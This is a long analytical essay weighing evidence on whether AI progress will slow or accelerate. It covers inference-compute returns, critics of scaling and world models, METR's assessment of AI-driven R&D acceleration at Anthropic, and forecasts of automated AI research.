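| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | One, or two with feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some, with no clear pattern |
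| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

Returns have nearly vanished on HealthBench and are small on SWE-Bench Pro, at least with these methods. The average gain on TerminalBench is close to zero, but that is because its usual budget was already close to the largest one tested.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Newer models improved mainly by solving problems that earlier ones could not solve at all and by succeeding more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. So the point at which extra computation stops helping has been moving. McFadyen and colleagues also found that both the oldest and the newest models tested levelled off in a simulated network attack with 32 milestones. The oldest seems to have stopped improving because it was stuck, and the newest because it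 had already completed most of the attack.

The gains would be smaller in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, but a user who doesn't know the solution can't tell which answer to keep. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it did not. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Extra inference compute also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

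### The AI100 panel and Toby Ord's forecast

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts for an assessment every five years. It published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. The first of the report's 12 takeaways is that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute (Smith 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin 2026) reports that the panel sees a shortage of new high-quality data and thinks computation for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

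That is a forecast of a change in method, though Constantin's headline makes it sound more like the end of progress. The last takeaway is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did, if the current pace holds. Stanford's AI Index, from the same institute, concluded earlier in 2026 that AI capability "is accelerating, not plateauing", in the words of OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Both findings can be true, because the panel described what developers put into their models and the AI Index described test scores.

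One member of the panel, Sara Hooker, had already argued for smaller models in an essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. News Anyway repeats its comparison of Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, with Llama 3 8B, which beat it a year later with about a 22nd of the parameters. The gap in training computation was much smaller. Llama 3 8B used roughly a fifth as much as Falcon, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The comparison shows how quickly methods and data improved, but size still helped, since Meta's larger Llama 3 70B did better than the 8B model.

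The panel's report states that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits do not yet appear in economic statistics or in companies' returns. This may be the more serious problem for scaling, which depends on investors continuing to pay for larger training runs.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. He argues that recent gains came largely from expanding reinforcement learning and inference compute, and that the cheap part of both expansions is over.

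If a developer starts by using 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and raises it until the two are equal, reinforcement learning grows 100-fold while total training computation only doubles. Another 100-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50, which would take about 2.6 years at the present growth rate. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training already match pretraining, so developers can't get another 100-fold increase by only doubling the total.

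Ord's argument is a good reason to expect this one source of progress to slow, but progress overall will slow only if nothing replaces it. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining error during 2026 suggests that pretraining may be becoming the main source of progress again, and algorithms are still becoming more efficient. Ord would be wrong if models released in 2027 and 2028 kept improving at the recent rate without a much steeper rise in spending. If they kept that pace only because companies spent far more, he would be right about the costs even without a slowdown.

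## The case that a new kind of system is needed

Some researchers think that even a company with unlimited money would not reach human-level AI by scaling today's models, because the models lack abilities that more computation will not supply. This goes further than the view that scaling will become too expensive, which someone can hold while believing that enough money would be sufficient. Several of the researchers who hold the stronger view have left large AI companies to build something different.

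Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys these efforts and concedes there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The critics argue mainly by comparison with people, who learn from little experience, keep learning all their lives, know how objects behave, and sometimes invent ideas nobody taught them.

### Learning from few examples

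In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply what they have learned less reliably to unfamiliar cases (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compares two students of competitive programming, one of whom practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

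AI systems get far more experience than people do. A person who heard and read 30,000 words every day for 15 years would take in about 164 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would drive 1,500 miles in that time, so the ratio is over 130,000 to 1. That ratio overstates how much practice the software needs, because Waymo's cars drove many of those miles after they could already drive.

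Evolution may also have given people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped our ability to do them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space.

Sutskever discusses one ingredient called a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, knows the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function, which lets a teenage driver notice bad driving without a teacher. But he says a value function would only make training faster, and he declines to describe the deeper principle he has in mind. His company, Safe Superintelligence,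 has raised $3 billion to pursue that principle.

Models can often pick up a new rule from a few examples in a prompt, so pretraining may give them part of the head start that evolution gave people. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 are weaker evidence of this ability, because developers had trained those systems on huge amounts of mathematics, and Sutskever's first student would have done well too. A better test would be whether a model could master an unfamiliar field from one textbook and a few exercises.

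### Learning after deployment

Once a developer releases a model, its parameters normally stay fixed, so it can repeat a mistake that a user corrected the day before unless some other program has stored the correction. Further training risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which adjusting the parameters to fit new material damages what the model learned earlier.

Sutskever thinks this gap has distorted the goal of the whole field. A person doesn't know how to do every job, but can learn most of them. Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel adds that copies of the system working in different jobs could pool what they learned, which people can't do.

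Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also counts the lack of lasting memory among the main faults of language models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in effect agrees. The Independent reported in December 2025 that he expected the next big breakthrough to be "infinite, perfect memory", and that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026.

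Developers already have a partial substitute, which is to have a model write notes and look them up later. Genewein and colleagues point out that some people call this continual learning even though no parameter changes. They cite a 2026 case in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That much code would probably not fit into any model's working memory, so the system must have relied on files, notes and tests.

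Notes preserve facts better than skills, though, and a model has to reread them. In the standard transformer design, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work of relating its tokens to one another. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid this, and retrieval programs can fetch only the relevant notes. But a version of the DeepMind report revised after the summer of 2026 still lists continual learning among the clear practical limits of today's models. Altman himself said at Stanford that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need a lot of judgment, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. The evidence for this gap is strong, but the companies building today's models are working hard to close it.

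### Models of the physical world

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end the following summer. AMI aims to build a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and how its own actions will affect them.

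Many video models predict a scene pixel by pixel. If there is a tree in the wind, such a model has to guess the position of every leaf, which nobody could predict. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene. A network called the encoder, E, turns the present scene x and the next scene y into lists of numbers. A second network, P, predicts the second list from the first and from the action a that the system takes. In simplified form, training reduces

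‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. The encoder can leave out the leaves because they don't help the prediction. An encoder that gave every scene the same summary would also bring the distance to zero, so designers have to add a rule that keeps the summaries informative. To plan, a robot tries out possible actions in P and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

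This has worked on a small scale. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before on command, but such planning is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target and found current models brittle. Independent groups would need to replicate those findings, since LeCun's colleagues have a stake in them.

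Other researchers have made the same move. Louis Castricato began to feel he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models, according to Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, recently raised $1 billion. Funding is weak evidence that the idea works, and AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". AMI has given no date for its first model.

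Altman agrees that world models matter for robotics, but it is harder to say whether office work needs them. Supporters of world models say it does, because launching a product also requires predicting what each step will cause. Nobody has yet shown that a system trained on video plans a product launch better than a language model does. The 2026 achievements that Genewein and colleagues list don't settle the question, because nearly all of them are in mathematics and software.

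If world models turn out to be necessary, the large companies may add them. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for large models that simulate the world. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* observes that even AMI, at its launch, presented world models as a complement to language models, a softer position than LeCun's earlier one.

### Forming new concepts

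Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models recombine these concepts well, but they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Lerchner argues that computation can't form new concepts without an agent that experiences the world and connects symbols to it.

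The report gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton or later. The writers think such a model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test of whether an AI system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said that today's systems clearly could not and that "there's still something missing".

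To close this gap, a system would have to form concepts from sensor data and test them by experiment. Progress would then depend partly on how fast chemicals react or organisms grow, no matter how many chips a company had.

The best available check is the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026. They produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some problems must take to solve. If these hold up, they are major discoveries. But people had posed all three questions and defined the terms used in them. The DeepMind report classes the automated proving of new theorems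 mostly as exploring an existing set of ideas rather than creating a new one. By that definition, AI systems have not crossed the barrier, though they can evidently do a great deal without crossing it.

Einstein's test is also far above ordinary human level. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and the median person of 1905 would not have discovered relativity either. Newton's successors had instruments, colleagues and two centuries, not just old books. The barrier is therefore a better argument about superintelligence than about human-level AI.

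### Where the best-known figures differ

People often list five names together as doubters of scaling, though they disagree about what is missing and what to do about it.

| Person | What he says is missing | What he is working on |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | World models, lasting memory and planning | JEPA-style systems at AMI Labs |
| Ilya Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | An undisclosed method at Safe Superintelligence |
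| Gary Marcus | A new architecture | Criticism of the scaling strategy |
| Demis Hassabis | The ability to invent theories like Einstein's | Language models and world models at Google DeepMind |
| Sam Altman | Perfect memory, and judgment on very long tasks | Larger language models at OpenAI |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that developers should combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Rules alone failed in earlier decades. In the 1970s researchers turned doctors' advice on infections into hundreds of if-then rules, but these left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. A combination looks more promising, since some of the proofs of 2026 came from language models working with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This gives Marcus's view some support, although the neural networks supplied the ideas.

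Altman is on the list largely because of one remark from early 2026, when someone asked him which field of research was undervalued. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as saying "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman thought it would be as big a gain as the transformer was over LSTMs, the earlier networks used for text. Marcus reads the remark as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

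In the quotation, Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, which doesn't imply that human-level AI needs one. He later told the Stanford audience that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided". In July 2026 he went further and said that we are "in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). He has a company to promote, so his confidence is weak evidence about scaling, but good evidence that he had not given up on it.

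### Human-level AI and the next release

Most of these critics are talking about human-level AI, and they expect the next few models to be better than the current ones. LeCun told Wired that language models are "probably going to become even more useful in a wide area of applications". Sutskever said that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", and that the companies using them could still earn "stupendous revenue". He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive 5 to 20 years from late 2025, or between 2030 and 2045. He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

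Neither an impressive model in 2027 nor a disappointing one would therefore settle whether the people calling for a new kind of system are right. Their forecast for the next release is close to that of the people they criticise. The dispute matters a great deal to a government planning for 2035, but a hospital deciding what software to buy next year can largely ignore it, apart from the warning that long jobs needing judgment will go badly.

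This also makes the critics' claims hard to test. For Sutskever, "human-level" means being able to learn any job, while the DeepMind report sets the bar at a median person's cognitive performance, so a system could meet one standard but not the other. The claims would be easier to judge if each critic named a task that no scaled-up language model will perform by a certain year.

### Why forecasts stop at a paradigm shift

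In *From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, June 2026), Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and longer memory as evolutions of current methods, because many researchers are already working on them with leading models. Their examples of possible paradigm shifts include brain-like chips, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit world models. They expect such shifts mainly when the current approach reaches its limits.

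The distinction depends partly on who is doing the research, so it can change even if the technology doesn't. The report treats robust internal world models as an active research direction for today's systems, but lists explicit world models as a possible shift. If Google added a JEPA-like component to its language models, LeCun could call it the new system he had asked for, while a defender of scaling could call it another refinement.

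Forecasters can extend a scaling trend because they have years of data on how computation, text and model size relate to performance. A new method would have its own scaling trend, and might need far less data or a different kind of chip. Forecasters have no data on a method that doesn't exist yet, so the report calls forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous". Forecasters can say that a shift might happen, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

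A shift to a new method might be hard to notice even when it arrives. According to Genewein and colleagues, a new method may show its advantages only at large scale, and reaching that scale takes money and engineering work on hardware designed for the old method. Sutskever is more optimistic, pointing out that AlexNet ran on two GPUs and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people were convinced by the transformer only as researchers tested it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. So a small company can find the next method but may need a large company's chips to show that it works.

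The report also gives a theoretical reason to think that no shift is needed. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Most of the difficulty is in prediction, and pretraining on a huge amount of text can be seen as a crude approximation of ideal prediction. If so, LeCun's complaint that language models only predict the next word is somewhat weaker, because predicting well enough requires modelling whatever produced the words.

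But no computer can run AIXI, and the writers call the argument incomplete. They also describe a problem with learning to act from other people's records. A doctor who prescribes insulin usually knows that the patient has diabetes, so in a medical record the prescription is evidence of the disease. A model that imitates the doctor may write the prescription itself and then treat it as evidence of diabetes. Reading more records would not fix this, but practice with real consequences might.

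### Barriers that models have already passed

Defenders of scaling reply that critics have been wrong about such limits before. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. Altman told his Stanford audience that a generation of researchers had held the field back because they were too sure of what scaling couldn't do. Genewein and colleagues also report that false statements, vulnerability to malicious instructions and several other supposed flaws of the method have eased somewhat with newer models.

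This record is a reason for caution about claims that models will never do something, particularly when the claim rests on a single question. It is weaker evidence against claims about how models learn, because a chatbot can answer the question about the table and still need tens of thousands of times more text than a child does. Developers also passed some barriers by changing their methods, as they did with training for reasoning, so the critics may have been right that the earlier methods were insufficient.

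The other reply is that AI systems may find the missing method themselves. Altman suggested that today's models are finally good enough to help look for a new architecture, and the DeepMind report says that AI short of human level could speed up the search. This is attractive given Sutskever's complaint that the industry has more companies than ideas. But automated research works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, as Lean does for proofs. Researchers have no agreed way to score how well a model generalises to things it has never seen, so poor generalisation, which Sutskever considers the most basic problem, may be among the hardest for an automated search to solve.

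## The case that AI will speed up its own progress

The next models will require research whether they come from scaling or from a new method, and AI systems now do part of that research. If AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate even if spending and chip supplies grew no faster than before. For years, outsiders had little evidence about this except what the companies chose to publish. Then METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Within a week, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

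### How the loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. A better model can do more research work, which is like hiring more researchers. The added labour raises total research effort, though perhaps not in proportion, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. More effort then produces a better model, which restarts the loop.

Whether the loop grows depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose a model gains 10 points on some index of ability, and each later round of the loop adds a fixed fraction of the previous gain.

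| Round | Loop returns half | Loop returns all | Loop returns 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 20.7 |
| Total | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |

Suppose AI makes a first gain of 10 points, and each gain helps produce the next. If each gain is half as large as the one before, the gains shrink and their total never passes 20 points. If each gain is as large as the one before, AI keeps improving by 10 points a round. If each gain is larger than the one before, progress accelerates, which is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Even then the growth may not last, because each gain can contribute less to the next as research gets harder.

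Companies also keep adding chips and staff. If those additions were worth 10 points every round and the loop returned half of each gain, progress would settle at 20 points a round, 10 from the loop and 10 from outside. AI can therefore double the pace of progress without setting off an explosion, and progress would still fade if the outside inputs stopped growing. A large measured speed-up shows that the loop exists, but not that it can sustain itself.

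### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work its staff did between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, headcounts, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff, excluding particularly sensitive topics. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's account of this access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

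The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the current trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

METR combined this with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for the scatter of scores around a trend line, not for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

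Anthropic had reported a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. The most striking part of the trend therefore depends on models that nobody outside the company can test independently.

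METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's best guess as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant to human researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

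METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments, or data. But it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. It also had only eleven weeks to learn what might hold back a company's research a year later.

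The estimate could be too high, because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. It could also be too low, since METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

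The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result is somewhat more believable when the evaluators did not expect it.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's full version, about 100 pages long, is not public. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on removed material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to.

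Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of its conclusions, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

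His reason is plausible, but according to thezvi, the cuts include the analysis of bottlenecks. How much faster Anthropic can go depends largely on whether its researchers are about to run short of chips for experiments, and only Anthropic and METR can examine that.

Both organisations also have interests to consider. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for such work, but accepts access to models from the companies it evaluates. Still, METR criticised its host, saying that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

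That criticism concerns an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, reads Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' findings as suggesting that AI has already produced the "dramatic acceleration" the policy describes.

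### Other explanations for the faster pace

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, thinks that METR may have measured the delayed effect of an older cause. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the doubling in the ECI's pace in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The trend for Anthropic's models also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025.

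Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to help much, so nobody credits them with OpenAI's speed-up that year. If large-scale training for reasoning doubled OpenAI's pace, it could have done the same for Anthropic a year later. Two separate doublings would have made the industry's leading edge four times as fast as the original trend, but nostalgebraist sees only one doubling, which different companies reached at different times.

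This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It also weakens one natural defence of METR's conclusion, that a one-time gain from a new training method should have worn off by October 2026. OpenAI's faster trend lasted long after 2024, so a lasting speed-up doesn't show that AI is doing the research. But METR had seen records of Anthropic's progress in reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though readers can't tell how strong that evidence is.

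A second speed-up at OpenAI would be better evidence, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning. Its pretraining error fell steeply during 2026, which may be a second speed-up, but the company attributes only a smaller part of the fall to automation.

dprkay suggests another way to read the chart. One large jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well. A jump alone does not. The difference matters for forecasting, because a jump from training a larger model would not repeat itself every year, while a steeper trend would continue. On that reading there is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than a single line through all the scores suggests.

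### What the companies say about their own research

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The average had been about half that a few months earlier, with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.

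METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May about Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. It cited the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and earlier research showing that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI assistance as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. Redwood thinks this very unlikely. A researcher who gets four times as much code written may honestly report a fourfold gain even though most of the working day goes no faster.

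Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but raises others. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who says colleagues disagree, tried to convert this into research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves. That is a big assumption, because AI can write long programs so easily that nobody needs to keep them concise.

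Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI "leads". Using its own models to make the ratings, it put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in about February 2028. Progress will probably be slower than that in the later stages, since companies tend to automate the easiest work first. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

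### Labour and research compute

These figures measure labour, but experiments also need chips. Karthik Tadepalli has answered the claims about AI's contribution with a simple model:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here, "progress" means the pace of progress, "labour" includes both human and AI work, and "research compute" is the computation available for experiments. Because the exponents add up to 1, quadrupling both inputs quadruples the pace. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies the pace by only 2.1. To double the pace without adding compute, a company needs 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour.

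The formula makes it possible to compare the estimates above, if research compute stays the same.

| Labour multiplied by | Source of the figure | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower bound, from merged code | 1.5× |
| 3.5 | Labour needed to double the pace | 2× |
| 4 | The claim about Mythos that Redwood doubts | 2.1× |
| 12 | Staff polls in October | 3.9× |

Kwa's lower bound is compatible with METR's estimate. The October poll results are too high to be compatible with that estimate, unless AI mainly speeds up work that was not holding research back.

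The formula also lowers the share of the speed-up attributable to AI. Suppose the pace doubled because labour and research compute both doubled. The extra compute alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.37 and the extra labour alone by 1.46, for a combined factor of 2. Measured in logarithms, so that the shares add up, compute accounts for 45% of the speed-up and labour for 55%. If part of the extra labour came from the company having 30% more researchers, AI's share would fall to about 34%. To account for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone would have to multiply labour by about 2.7.

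METR's finding about training computation does not answer this, because a company can run many more experiments without its largest training runs growing any faster. The answer depends on whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Companies were also adding chips and staff quickly in 2024 and 2025, yet Anthropic's pace of progress held steady. If Anthropic needed those additions just to maintain that pace, because improvements were getting harder to find, then only additions beyond the old rate can explain the acceleration. The formula has no term for this, so entering the whole increase in chips would understate AI's contribution.

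The result also depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Doubling the pace would take 2.7 times the labour if the exponent were 0.7, and about 10 times if it were 0.3. METR saw figures on computation and headcount, but the public report doesn't include enough of them for readers to work out AI's share.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The boldest forecast to follow METR's report came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The measured pace is 1.9 times the old one, and crediting AI with roughly 80% of that increase gives about 1.7.

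Speeding up progress to 1.7 times its old pace requires more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Under Tadepalli's formula, it would take 2.6 times the labour if research compute stayed fixed.

They forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

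Their methods give a range of dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
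| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on reports by Anthropic or its staff, and METR's assessment influenced the forecasters more than any other source. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the acceleration, several of the dates would move later together.

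The February date also depends on a simulation that may be wrong. The group ran its own simulation under many different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the simulation had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The world may be on one of the model's rare fast paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case its fast paths can't be used to predict what comes next. Lifland and colleagues accept that something in the model went wrong and offer several tentative explanations. When they also require AI's contribution in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the dates move later.

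The group also used METR's figure to check its old scenario, *AI 2027*. While calling for an industry-wide pause, it reported that AI's contribution to the pace of research is about five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison deserves attention because this contribution is one of the scenario's central quantities, but it covers only one measure and relies on a figure that METR itself considers very uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2-fold, and reality might not be ahead of the scenario at all.

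### Whether the loop is strong enough to run away

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, so companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. In November, Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, citing data from OpenAI and Google.

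A feedback loop has a strength of 1 if it returns all of each gain. Naam's estimate for today's loop is 0.1 to 0.2. In the simple model described earlier, that would make steady progress 11% to 25% faster than without AI. The AI Futures Project's 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a strength of about 0.41, which is at least twice Naam's estimate but well below 1.

METR's wide range makes it hard to choose between them. If AI causes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, the loop's strength is about 0.19 when the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, which is inside Naam's range, and about 0.62 when it is threefold. The comparison is rough because Naam's measure may differ from this one, and because a loop's full strength is not yet visible while it is still speeding up. Naam wrote in September, before METR's report, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data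 could change his conclusions.

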